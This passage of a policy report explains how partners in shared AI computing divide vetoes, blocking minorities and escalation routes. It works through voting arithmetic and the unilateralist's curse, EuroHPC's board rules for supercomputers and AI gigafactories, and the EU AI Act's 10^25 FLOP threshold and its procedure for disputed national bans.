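# Vetoes, escalation and common safety thresholds in international agreements on shared AI computing and deployments

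## What partners in shared AI computing have to agree on

Developers train large AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips and need many more to serve the finished models to users. Few countries have enough chips, so states and companies share computing by buying a machine together, putting one country's chips in another's data centre, or using a model that a foreign company runs. The partners often disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One government may think a model is safe enough to release while another wants its training halted. Their agreements therefore need rules on who can stop a disputed use, who can proceed despite an objection, where the dispute goes next, and what level of danger triggers the same duties for every partner.

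### Three ways of sharing

In the simplest arrangement, several states jointly own a machine. They pay into a common body, which buys the machine and allocates time on it. Europe's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking works roughly like this, as would most proposed treaties for jointly building frontier AI (models at or near the highest capability reached so far). The owners have votes, and the outcome of a dispute among them depends on the voting rule.

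Control is split when a machine stands in one country and runs on another's chips, as in the Gulf data centres that use American hardware. The host state, where the machine stands, controls the land, the electricity and the courts. The exporting state controls the chips through export licences, which are government permissions to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad, often with conditions attached. The two states have no joint vote, but each can use its own controls to stop the machine.

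In the most common arrangement, a company in one country runs a model that people in other countries use, and no hardware is shared. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. The users' governments can ban a foreign model at home but cannot keep it running once the company or its government withdraws it, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned from a June 2026 order.

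Real projects mix these arrangements, since a chip's owner and user are often different parties, and the chip may be in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, rent most of their computing from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and the big American cloud companies fairly often build data centres abroad. One training run may then depend on a developer, a cloud company, a host state and an exporting state, any of which can interrupt it. Some states also use "digital embassies", keeping data or running workloads in a foreign data centre under agreed legal protections, as Estonia does under an agreement with Luxembourg. *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, by Li of the World Economic Forum and Mueller of the consultancy Bain & Company, lists what partners should settle before they enter any of these deals: whose law applies when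 laws conflict or a government invokes emergency powers, who can physically enter the facility, and how a partner can leave. The list is sensible, but it doesn't cover whose decision should prevail when the partners disagree.

### Why states share

The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. These October 2026 estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. All other countries got the remaining 18 per cent between 2022 and June 2026, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The American lead may still be growing. A Hindi-language explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live cites an Epoch AI figure of about 78 per cent for the American share of capacity added in the first half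 of 2026, and puts India's share of world computing at 1.6 per cent.

Policy papers still cite an older Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips) in May 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Epoch AI's newer estimate instead uses customs and production data to work out where chips ended up, so comparing the two gives little evidence of whether China's share fell.

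Ownership and manufacturing are also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even a machine that five states own outright therefore depends on a supplier that may be outside their agreement.

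*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for pooling. It argues that a mid-sized country acting alone must either rely on American or Chinese systems or fall behind economically and militarily. If it relies on them, the supplier can restrict service, hold back the best models or copy sensitive data. Pooling helps because partners can split the cost of training a model, which is the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. The cost of running the model still rises with the number of users in each country. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

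Some advocates of such a partnership concede that openly released models may do for many commercial uses. A country that needs only those has less reason to accept a partner's veto. Slow negotiation is another difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it will grow roughly sixfold while partners spend two years negotiating a purchase.

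### The decisions and the terms

Partners can disagree over four decisions. They usually have to decide first who gets time on the machine, and whether that includes armed forces, private companies or researchers from countries outside the agreement. Then they have to decide which training runs start. Once a model is finished, they decide whether to deploy it, which means making it available to users inside or outside the organisation that built it. At any point, they may also have to decide whether to interrupt a training run or withdraw a model that people already use.

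A *veto* is one party's power to block a decision that the others support. A *blocking minority* is a group of parties with enough combined votes to do the same. A *right to proceed alone* allows a party to go ahead with a use even if its partners object. Written agreements do not always mention these powers, and some come from outside the agreement. For example, a government can in practice veto a machine by refusing it an export licence, even if the partners' charter gives that government no veto.

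*Escalation* means moving an unresolved dispute or a safety alarm to a higher or outside body, usually within a time limit. The *fallback rule* is what applies until the parties agree. It tends to get too little attention, even though it determines who benefits from delay. Delay helps the objector if nothing may run until everyone consents, but it helps whoever is using the machine if the machine keeps running during talks.

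A *common threshold* is a level of computing power, capability or risk at which all parties have agreed that the same duties apply. Computing power is the easiest of these to count. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetical step. Partners can agree, for example, that any training run above a certain number of FLOP needs an outside safety test. This settles when a test is required, but the partners may still disagree about what to do with the result, and then they have to vote.

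### Counting votes

Many international bodies give members votes in proportion to what they pay. Let the total number of votes be T and the quota, the number needed to pass a decision, be q. A party with weight w has a veto if

T − w < q,

because the others cannot reach the quota without it. At the International Monetary Fund amendments need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States is the only member with more than 15 per cent, so it alone can block them.

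Suppose five partners in a shared machine hold 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 votes, and decisions need 75 of the 100. The largest partner has a veto, because the others hold only 60 votes. The partner with 20 votes has no veto, because the others hold 80, but it can block a decision together with the smallest partner, which leaves only 70. A partner with 15 votes and the partner with 10 cannot block a decision, because the others hold exactly 75. If the quota were 76, they could, which is why negotiators argue over small differences in these numbers.

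The same reasoning applies when each party has one vote and k of n parties must approve. A group can block a decision if fewer than k parties remain outside it, so the smallest blocking group has n − k + 1 members. With five partners, any three can block if three approvals are required, any two can block if four are required, and every partner has a veto if approval must be unanimous.

### How the voting rule sets the safety standard

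In a hypothetical group, five partners agree on how risky a training run is but differ on how much risk they will accept. Their limits for the risk of serious harm are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 per cent, and each votes for any run within its limit. If approval must be unanimous, only runs with a risk of 1 per cent or less go ahead. If three approvals are enough, the limit rises to 3 per cent. If any partner may proceed alone, it rises to 10 per cent, and the other four are also exposed to that risk when the harm can cross borders. The partners' own limits are the same in all three cases, so the charter's approval rule determines whose limit applies.

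The order reverses when partners decide whether to stop a running model. Each partner wants it stopped once the risk exceeds that partner's own limit, so the cautious partner asks first and the tolerant one last.

| Votes needed | A run can start at a risk of up to | A running model stops at a risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |

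Requiring unanimity for every decision is therefore less prudent than it looks, because it gives each partner a veto on both starting and stopping a run. The most cautious partner can prevent a run from starting, but the most tolerant can keep it going once it has started. Suppose five partners approve a run at an estimated risk of 1 per cent, and tests halfway through raise the estimate to 8 per cent. Four want to stop, but the fifth refuses, so the run continues, even though a single objection could have prevented it from starting.

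Partners can close this gap in two ways. One is to let any minority large enough to block a run from starting also stop it later. If starting takes k approvals out of n, stopping should then take n − k + 1 votes. With five partners, that means one vote if starting requires all five approvals and two if it requires four. The other is to have every approval expire after a fixed period. A run that needs fresh consent each month has to meet the starting threshold each month, and it ends if partners don't respond or can't agree. The drawback of both is that a partner that can halt a costly machine at will can also threaten to do so to win concessions unrelated to safety.

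The example leaves out bargaining, in which a cautious state might accept a risk of 2 per cent in return for more machine time. The example also assumes that every veto makes the arrangement safer, but that depends on who holds the veto. In the weighted example above, only the partner with 40 votes has a veto. If that partner is the one that accepts a 10 per cent risk, its veto over starting adds no caution.

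### When partners misjudge the risk

So far the five partners have agreed on the facts. Usually they will not, and then the number of parties able to act alone becomes a danger in itself, even if all of them mean well. Three philosophers, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out why. Suppose N agents each consider a step whose true value to everyone is V, and V is negative. No agent knows V. Each forms an estimate with a random error and acts if the estimate comes out positive. If each has a probability p of making that mistake, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one acts is

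1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that at least one agent goes ahead approaches certainty as the number of agents, N, rises. The agent with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome for the group, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it, and with just four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

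If any of five partners can proceed alone, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous run safe, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A veto creates the opposite problem. If the run is harmless but each partner has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse form of the same unilateralist's curse, and they cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

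Their preferred remedies include a majority vote, which follows the middle estimate instead of an extreme one. A majority vote keeps both kinds of error rare. If three of the five partners must approve, the group starts a harmful run or blocks a harmless one only when at least three partners err, and the chance of each mistake is 0.9 per cent. Requiring four approvals cuts the chance of starting a harmful run to about 0.05 per cent but raises the chance of blocking a harmless one to 8 per cent. Under unanimity, the chance of starting a harmful run falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance of blocking a harmless one rises to 41 per cent.

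The best rule then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If harmful and harmless proposals are equally common, raising the number of required approvals from three to four is worthwhile when wrongly starting a run is more than 9 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. Raising it from four to five is worthwhile only when that ratio is above 729. Someone who thinks a frontier training run could end in catastrophe may well accept such a ratio. It would be absurd for allocating ordinary research time, which is a reason to use different voting rules for different decisions on the same machine.

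The argument has critics. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* concedes that history does not clearly favour conformity, since many advances began with people who defied their peers, and a reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies were perhaps too deferential for other reasons. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, disputes that agents are inherently subject to the curse. That seems right, since agents who know about the problem can demand a wider margin before they act, and the original paper calculates how wide it should be. But this remedy requires each state to distrust its own assessment because others might be equally well informed, which governments rarely do unprompted. A charter can require them to do so.

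Partners also have to agree on who should vote. If each case is left to national law, the unilateralist's curse recurs among countries, because the country with the most optimistic view of the project is the most likely to permit it. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who bear the consequences. Vashistha (2026) makes a similar complaint in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, that most of the world has little say in how AI is built and tested. Bostrom and colleagues, however, doubt whether a state that intends to go ahead regardless of the result should get a vote at all, and a partner with a right to proceed alone is in much the same position.

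All these percentages assume that the partners err independently, but partners who share a machine probably do not, since they may read the same test report by the same developer. If their errors coincide completely, they are all wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the voting rule makes no difference. Suppose instead that they share a single judgement half the time and judge separately the other half. The chance that at least one wrongly proceeds falls from 41 to 25 per cent, so the curse weakens. But the chance that all five approve a harmful run rises from 1 in 100,000 to 5 per cent, barely better than the 5.4 per cent under a simple majority. Unanimity also still blocks a harmless run a quarter of the time. In that situation, a fourth or fifth required signature adds very little safety, and a second testing team with its own methods and its own access to the model would add more.

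## Votes and access on Europe's jointly owned supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg whose members include the EU, its 27 member states and twelve other countries. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* puts EuroHPC's budget at €8.2 billion. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory for frontier models, would use the same legal form.

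The founding law is the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), and its annexed Statutes contain the voting rules. Two amendments adapted it to AI. The first, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), added "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with machines for training AI and staff who help start-ups use them. The second, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), added "AI gigafactories", meant for training and running very large models. According to the 2026 regulation's preamble, the next frontier models will need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories have.

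### Who owns, hosts and pays

The Joint Undertaking owns the most powerful machines, including those designed for AI. The EU budget covers up to half the cost of buying and running them, and the host state, or several states in a hosting consortium, covers the rest. For smaller "mid-range" machines, the EU pays up to 35 per cent, and the Joint Undertaking owns only the share the EU paid for.

Every machine must be located in an EU member state. A "hosting entity", typically a national supercomputing centre, runs it under a contract with the Joint Undertaking. Five years after a top machine passes its acceptance test, the partners may end their joint ownership by transferring it to the hosting entity, which pays for its remaining value. The transfer also ends the partners' votes on that machine. By then, its chips will probably be too old to be of much use for frontier training.

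Companies pay most of the cost of a gigafactory. The EU contributes up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match that. A consortium of companies and other investors pays the rest and all the running costs. If the EU and the states each pay 17 per cent, the consortium pays 66 per cent. The EU can take its share as part-ownership for at least five years or buy computing time in advance.

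### The voting rules

A Governing Board takes the joint decisions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has one seat on behalf of the Union, and each participating state has one. Two industry associations belong to the Joint Undertaking but can only observe. The board must seek consensus first and votes if that fails.

The Union holds half the votes and cannot split them. Every voting rule requires its support, so the Commission can veto any board decision but cannot pass one alone. The rules differ in how they divide the other half of the votes.

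| Decision | Who votes besides the Union | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, new members, access rules for the Union's share of supercomputer time | All participating states, equally | The Union and at least half of the states |
| Planning new supercomputers and choosing their hosts | EU member states only | The Union and 55% of the member states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a supercomputer, and its later transfer, sale or scrapping | States that pay for it, by contribution | 75% of all votes |
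| Selecting gigafactories, access rules for the Union's share of their time | EU member states only | The Union and 55% of the member states, with 65% of their population |
| Decisions about a gigafactory's public governance body | States that pay for it, by contribution | 75% of all votes |

Research programmes need two rounds, first with all participating states voting equally and then with EU member states alone.

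With 39 participating states, an ordinary decision needs the support of the Union and at least 20 states. Absent members count in the total, so a state that misses the meeting in effect votes against. Where only the 27 EU states vote, 15 have to agree, so 13 can block. A smaller group can also block if it has more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy could do so together, since they have nearly half. The Statutes set no minimum number of states for blocking on population, whereas the EU's own Council requires at least four.

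The contribution-weighted vote applies to choosing a machine's supplier and deciding what happens to it at the end of its life, but not to deciding who uses it. A state that paid nothing towards a computer has no vote on buying or selling it, but has the same vote as the main funder on access to the Union's share of computing time.

Each state can also veto the use of its national contribution to fund an applicant established on its territory if the grant conflicts with the state's strategic priorities. This veto gives the state no power over what other countries' researchers run on a shared machine.

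### A worked example

The contributions in this example are invented. A supercomputer costs €400 million over its life. The Union pays €200 million and has 50 votes. Four states pay the rest. A, the host, pays €80 million and has 20 votes, B pays €60 million and has 15, C pays €40 million and has 10, and D pays €20 million and has 5. Choosing a supplier takes 75 votes.

The Union has a veto because the states together hold only 50 votes. No single state has a veto, because the other partners hold 80 votes even without A. A and B can block a decision together, as can A and C, or B, C and D, but A and D cannot, because the remaining partners hold exactly the 75 votes needed to pass it.

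If C drops out and A takes over its €40 million, A holds 30 votes and the others 70, so A has a veto. In general, a state gains a veto over these decisions by paying more than half of the states' total contribution. A state that hosts a machine alone always has a veto.

The Union keeps its 50 votes even if it pays less. It might pay 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory and still hold half the votes on the board, while the companies that pay two-thirds hold none. The companies keep day-to-day control, however.

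### Who gets the computing time

The Union's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost. This is at most half on the largest machines and at most 35 per cent on mid-range machines. The rest belongs to the host state or to the states in the hosting consortium, which must agree on how to split it. The Regulation has no fallback rule for a consortium that fails to agree.

For the Union's share, the board sets the access conditions in advance. Researchers and companies apply in open calls, and independent reviewers usually assess the proposals, so the states do not normally vote on individual projects. Public bodies and small companies doing research or innovation generally pay nothing. Commercial users pay market prices and can use no more than 20 per cent of the Union's time on each machine.

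A state can probably give its own share to a user whom its partners would refuse, which in effect lets it proceed alone. The Statutes let the board set access conditions only for the Union's share, and no article requires a state to submit its own users for approval. However, machines not reserved for industry must primarily serve publicly funded research, the public sector and innovation by smaller companies. Article 16 also gives the board the power to grant time to organisations from "any third country", and does not limit that power to the Union's share. On that wording, a state would need the board's approval to give its time to an American or Chinese laboratory, but not to give it to a reckless company at home. The consortium's contract could impose tighter limits.

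If the four states in the example disagree about whether to allow a dangerous training run, the most tolerant of them can therefore admit it. Small shares offer some protection by limiting how much computing time each state can allocate. D has only 5 per cent of the hours, but that equals about 18 days a year on the whole machine, which may be enough to train a sizeable model.

### Civilian and military use

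Under the 2021 text, use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications". In January 2026 the Council of the EU removed those words and added "security-use needs" to the purposes the Joint Undertaking's technologies should serve. The 2021 wording did not ban military work, so the change matters less than it may appear to.

An exception in the 2021 text also still applies. If the Union asks, the executive director must grant direct access for emergencies or for cases that the Union considers essential to its security and defence. The board sets the terms of such access beforehand but does not vote on individual requests, so a participating state can't use the board to stop a military project it objects to. For gigafactories, the board sets separate rules on security-related projects that use the Union's computing time, and only the Commission and EU member states vote on those rules.

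A state can now argue more easily for using its own computing hours for defence. The purposes that remain in Article 16 include "public sector applications", which arguably cover a defence ministry's work.

### No safety threshold for the models

Neither the Regulation nor its AI amendments make access depend on how dangerous a model is. They set no FLOP limit, require no capability tests before a training run, and define no level of risk at which the host must halt a run. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most powerful models whichever machine they use, but EuroHPC's founding law does not make access conditional on complying with the Act.

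A sentence that the Council of the EU added in 2024 comes closest to a safety condition. Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" models in line with Union values are eligible on supercomputers designed or upgraded for AI. The amendment defines neither term. Because the condition applies to proposals, before the model is trained or tested, it is a weak check on abilities that appear only during training. The gigafactory rules have no equivalent, even though those sites are meant for the largest models.

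The board could add a common threshold itself. For supercomputers, the Commission and 20 participating states could require an outside test of any run above a set number of FLOP. For gigafactories, the Commission would need the larger majority of EU member states. Either rule would clearly bind only the Union's share, which is at most half the time on a large supercomputer and about 17 per cent of the time on a gigafactory. A developer who disliked the test could seek computing time from a host state or a company. A condition in every hosting contract would cover more of the machine's time, and the partners could add one before releasing any money.

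Stopping a run is even harder, because no article provides for suspending a project on safety grounds once it has been allocated computing time. The access rules can be tightened only if the Commission and half of the states agree, and the old rules remain in force until then. The hosting entity can physically switch a machine off, but its contract obliges it to provide access while protecting the computer, personal data and trade secrets. These duties do not cover danger from the model itself.

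### Foreign companies in gigafactories

The gigafactory rules are much stricter about foreign control than about dangerous models. Article 12b(3), numbered 12b(2) in the draft, restricts or excludes companies from non-participating states where their involvement would conflict with the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. A call for bids can admit companies from other countries if they meet security requirements. The restrictions do not, in principle, apply to companies from a country that has signed a gigafactory cooperation agreement with the EU. The body that signs the hosting contract for the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or companies established there.

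These restrictions were negotiated. The Council of the EU's summary of the compromise text lists stronger safeguards against outside entities and adjusted voting rights for the participating states among the changes.

Each gigafactory also has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that put public money into that site. The consortium needs this body's approval before making an access agreement with a foreign entity that "might raise concerns" about the Union's interests. It also needs approval to change the site's ultimate ownership, move critical equipment out of the EU or significantly change the site's strategic purpose.

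This is a real veto, but the Regulation does not settle who judges whether a foreign customer might raise concerns, and a consortium that wants the business has a reason to judge leniently. The Regulation also leaves the governance body's working arrangements to each hosting contract, so one site could require unanimity and another a simple majority. Because the veto depends on the customer's nationality, the body could stop a foreign laboratory from renting time for a harmless model, while a European company would need no approval to train a far riskier one.

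### The call for gigafactories

The first call for gigafactories, for up to seven sites, opened on 30 July 2026. The planned investment is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors. Only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

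Bids were originally due on 12 November, but TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* later gave deadlines of 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported another extension, to 30 December, for the lot in which a Spanish consortium is bidding. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027, and construction is to start the same year. The gigafactory voting rules therefore do not yet apply to any working site.

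According to El Derecho, EuroHPC and 18 member states plan to buy access to the winning sites jointly. This suggests that they will buy computing time in advance rather than own part of the sites. If so, the states will have weighted votes on a site only for as long as the purchase contract lasts, and any later dispute over the site's use would depend on the contract's terms.

One bid would spread a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Telia and Nokia lead it with three partners, including the British cloud company Nscale. If the four governments paid equal amounts, each would hold 12.5 of the 100 votes on the board. It would take three of them to block a decision, because the Union and any two governments would together have exactly the 75 votes needed to pass it.

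The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware. The US government would therefore have a practical veto over these sites too, through its export licences.

### What Canada gained

Canada became the 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, at an EU–Canada summit in Montreal, as OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* reported. Canadian researchers and businesses can apply for time on JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first machine capable of a billion billion operations a second, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Clubic ranks JUPITER fifth in the world for computing power and Canada's best supercomputer 95th.

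Canada's right to apply may predate the announcements. Canada joined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in July 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Canada latest to join EU Horizon Europe research programme*. EuroHPC's founding law had already opened the EU's share of machines bought after 2020 to users from countries associated with that programme.

A seat on the board is a clearer gain, because the Statutes give Canada the same vote as any other participating state on the budget, new members and access rules for the Union's share of supercomputer time. Canada holds one thirty-ninth of half the votes, or about 1.3 per cent. Its arrival raised the number of states needed for these decisions from 19 to 20. Canada also votes in the first round on research programmes. If it helps pay for a machine, it gets votes on that machine in proportion to its contribution.

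Canada has no vote on where new supercomputers go, which gigafactories win or who gets the Union's time on them, because only the EU's members make those decisions. It can therefore help write safety conditions for today's supercomputers but not for the gigafactories, which are meant to train the largest models. Because Canada is now a participating state, its companies can join gigafactory consortia without a special agreement, but they cannot control the body that signs the contract.

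Canada is also building its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that Canada would be open to making the machine part of the European network. Present rules require jointly owned EuroHPC supercomputers to be in an EU member state, so the Canadian machine couldn't become one. But participating states can voluntarily connect their own machines, and Canada would then presumably keep the final say over who used its machine.

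Canada's entry did not add a safety threshold to EuroHPC's rules. The Canadian government has separately suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate AI models internationally, based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the summit that the risks were global but that the AI Act had no international equivalent.

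### Where a dispute goes

Escalation is slow for a state that is alone in its concern. The board is only required to meet twice a year. The Commission, the chair or a majority of the participating states can call an extraordinary meeting, and the executive director can call one when a member fails to pay. A single government worried about a training run cannot call one itself, so it has to persuade the chair, the Commission or 19 other states, and the Statutes set no deadline for a response.

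A state that loses a vote cannot appeal to a higher body within the Joint Undertaking. The Court of Justice of the European Union hears disputes over hosting contracts for both supercomputers and gigafactories. EU law governs those contracts, and the host country's law applies to matters EU law does not cover. Under the EU treaties, a member state can also ask the Court to annul an unlawful act of an EU body. These routes suit complaints that someone broke a contract or exceeded their powers, but they are poorly suited to disputes over whether a 2 per cent risk is acceptable, unless the contract sets a risk limit.

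The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of bad administration in the Joint Undertaking's decisions. Its recommendations are not binding, so a complaint cannot force anyone to halt a run.

Partners can also use funding to put pressure on each other. A state that does not pay what it promised loses its votes until it does, and the board can expel it. The Commission can reduce or suspend the Union's funding if the other members fall short on theirs. Any member can leave with six months' notice, but it remains bound by commitments made before it gave notice. If the Union itself leaves, the Joint Undertaking has to wind up.

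## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and its procedure for disputed bans

Since 2024, the EU's 27 member states have had a common law on AI sold in their shared market. This law, the AI Act, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Unlike EuroHPC's rules, the Act sets a safety threshold for models in every member state. It also sets deadlines for disputes in which one state bans an AI product and another wants to keep it on sale.

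The EU amended the Act for the first time in July 2026, with a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the main rules for "high-risk" AI products and gave Brussels sole charge of enforcement for some others, but kept the compute threshold. Osborne Clarke's comparison, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the amended text.

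### The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes them once the total computing used to train a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A common rule of thumb for that total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. An Nvidia H100 chip manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days and 100,000 in three.

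A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It may have to do so before training ends, since it usually fixes the model's size and data in advance. With the notification, it can argue that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as setting separate tests for capability and risk. On that reading, a developer could concede that its model is highly capable and still contest the classification. But the developer must prove its case, and the classification stands if the Commission isn't persuaded. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime.

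The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Only one of the Commission's criteria concerns computing. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

Developers of classified models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. They do not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model. The Act also does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so it gives a member state no way to stop a partner's training run on a shared machine.

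The Commission changes the threshold by adopting a "delegated act", a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council can reject it within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Under the EU treaties, the Council can object only by a qualified majority, so no single state can veto a change. The old threshold applies until a change takes effect.

### Training compute as a measure of risk

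Regulators can estimate a model's training compute, but not its abilities, before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an objective proxy that allows early intervention, and argues that capability tests should not be the primary threshold because they cannot account for every risk. A compute threshold also spares most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. States that distrust each other also have reason to prefer a compute threshold, because a compute figure leaves less room for argument than a test result.

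*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the threshold spares smaller developers only if it rises as chips improve and budgets grow, and that the Act contains no formula for raising it. The paper cites a proposal to move the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, with regular reviews. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁶ FLOP for its reporting rules. Draft treaties propose outright caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). These caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand, so probably nobody has good evidence of where the danger begins.

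Raising the threshold would also leave more specialised models below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained on about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, because of its other properties. Such a model may matter for biological risk while using far less computing than a leading chatbot.

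The newer difficulty is that the threshold does not count the computing used to run a model after training. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2 × N operations for each token it produces. If it works through a problem in 50,000 tokens instead of 500, it uses about 100 times as much computing and may get a much better answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes this gap and cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities from below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of computing when running it. The first three build on earlier computing, so counting that computing towards the new model's total would make them less useful for avoiding the rule.

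*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators also depend on developers' own figures. With jointly owned machines, the operator can check a developer's total against its own records of how many chips the developer had and for how long.

The Act uses its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to decide who must test and report. These objections matter less for that purpose than they would for a ban on models above the threshold, where they would be decisive. Some companies also have voluntary capability thresholds, which can catch dangers that a FLOP count misses.

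The Act handles the two possible mistakes unequally. A developer has every reason to complain if its harmless model lands above the threshold, but a reason to keep quiet if its dangerous model falls below it. The developer must notify the Commission of high-impact capabilities at any level of computing, but below the threshold it judges its own model. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat too low, since a false alarm leads only to testing and paperwork.

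### When one state bans a product

Articles 79 to 82 cover AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, supervise most of these systems.

A regulator with sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it, but has no deadline. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The company is supposed to correct every copy it has made available in the EU. If the company fails to act, the regulator restricts or bans the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay.

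If neither the other states nor the Commission then object within three months, the measure counts as justified and regulators elsewhere must restrict the system too. Silence therefore counts in favour of the ban, whereas on EuroHPC's board it counts against a proposal.

An objection escalates the dispute to the Commission under Article 81 but does not lift the ban. The Commission consults the company and the state that imposed the ban, and must decide within six months of the original notification. A state that objects on the last day leaves the Commission only three months. If the Commission finds the ban justified, all member states must restrict the system; otherwise, the state that imposed the ban must lift it. The Commission can also open this procedure itself when it thinks a ban breaches EU law.

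In an invented example, a company sells recruitment software built on another company's model. Austria's regulator finds that the software breaks the rules, and Ireland's disagrees.

| Date | What happens | In Austria | In Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2028 | Austria orders the company to correct the software | On sale | On sale |
| 28 February | The 15 working days run out | On sale | On sale |
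| 1 March | Austria bans the software and notifies the others | Banned | On sale |
| 1 June | Last day for Ireland to object | Banned | On sale |
| 1 September | Last day for the Commission to decide | Banned | On sale |
| After the decision | Both states carry it out | Banned or on sale | Same as Austria |

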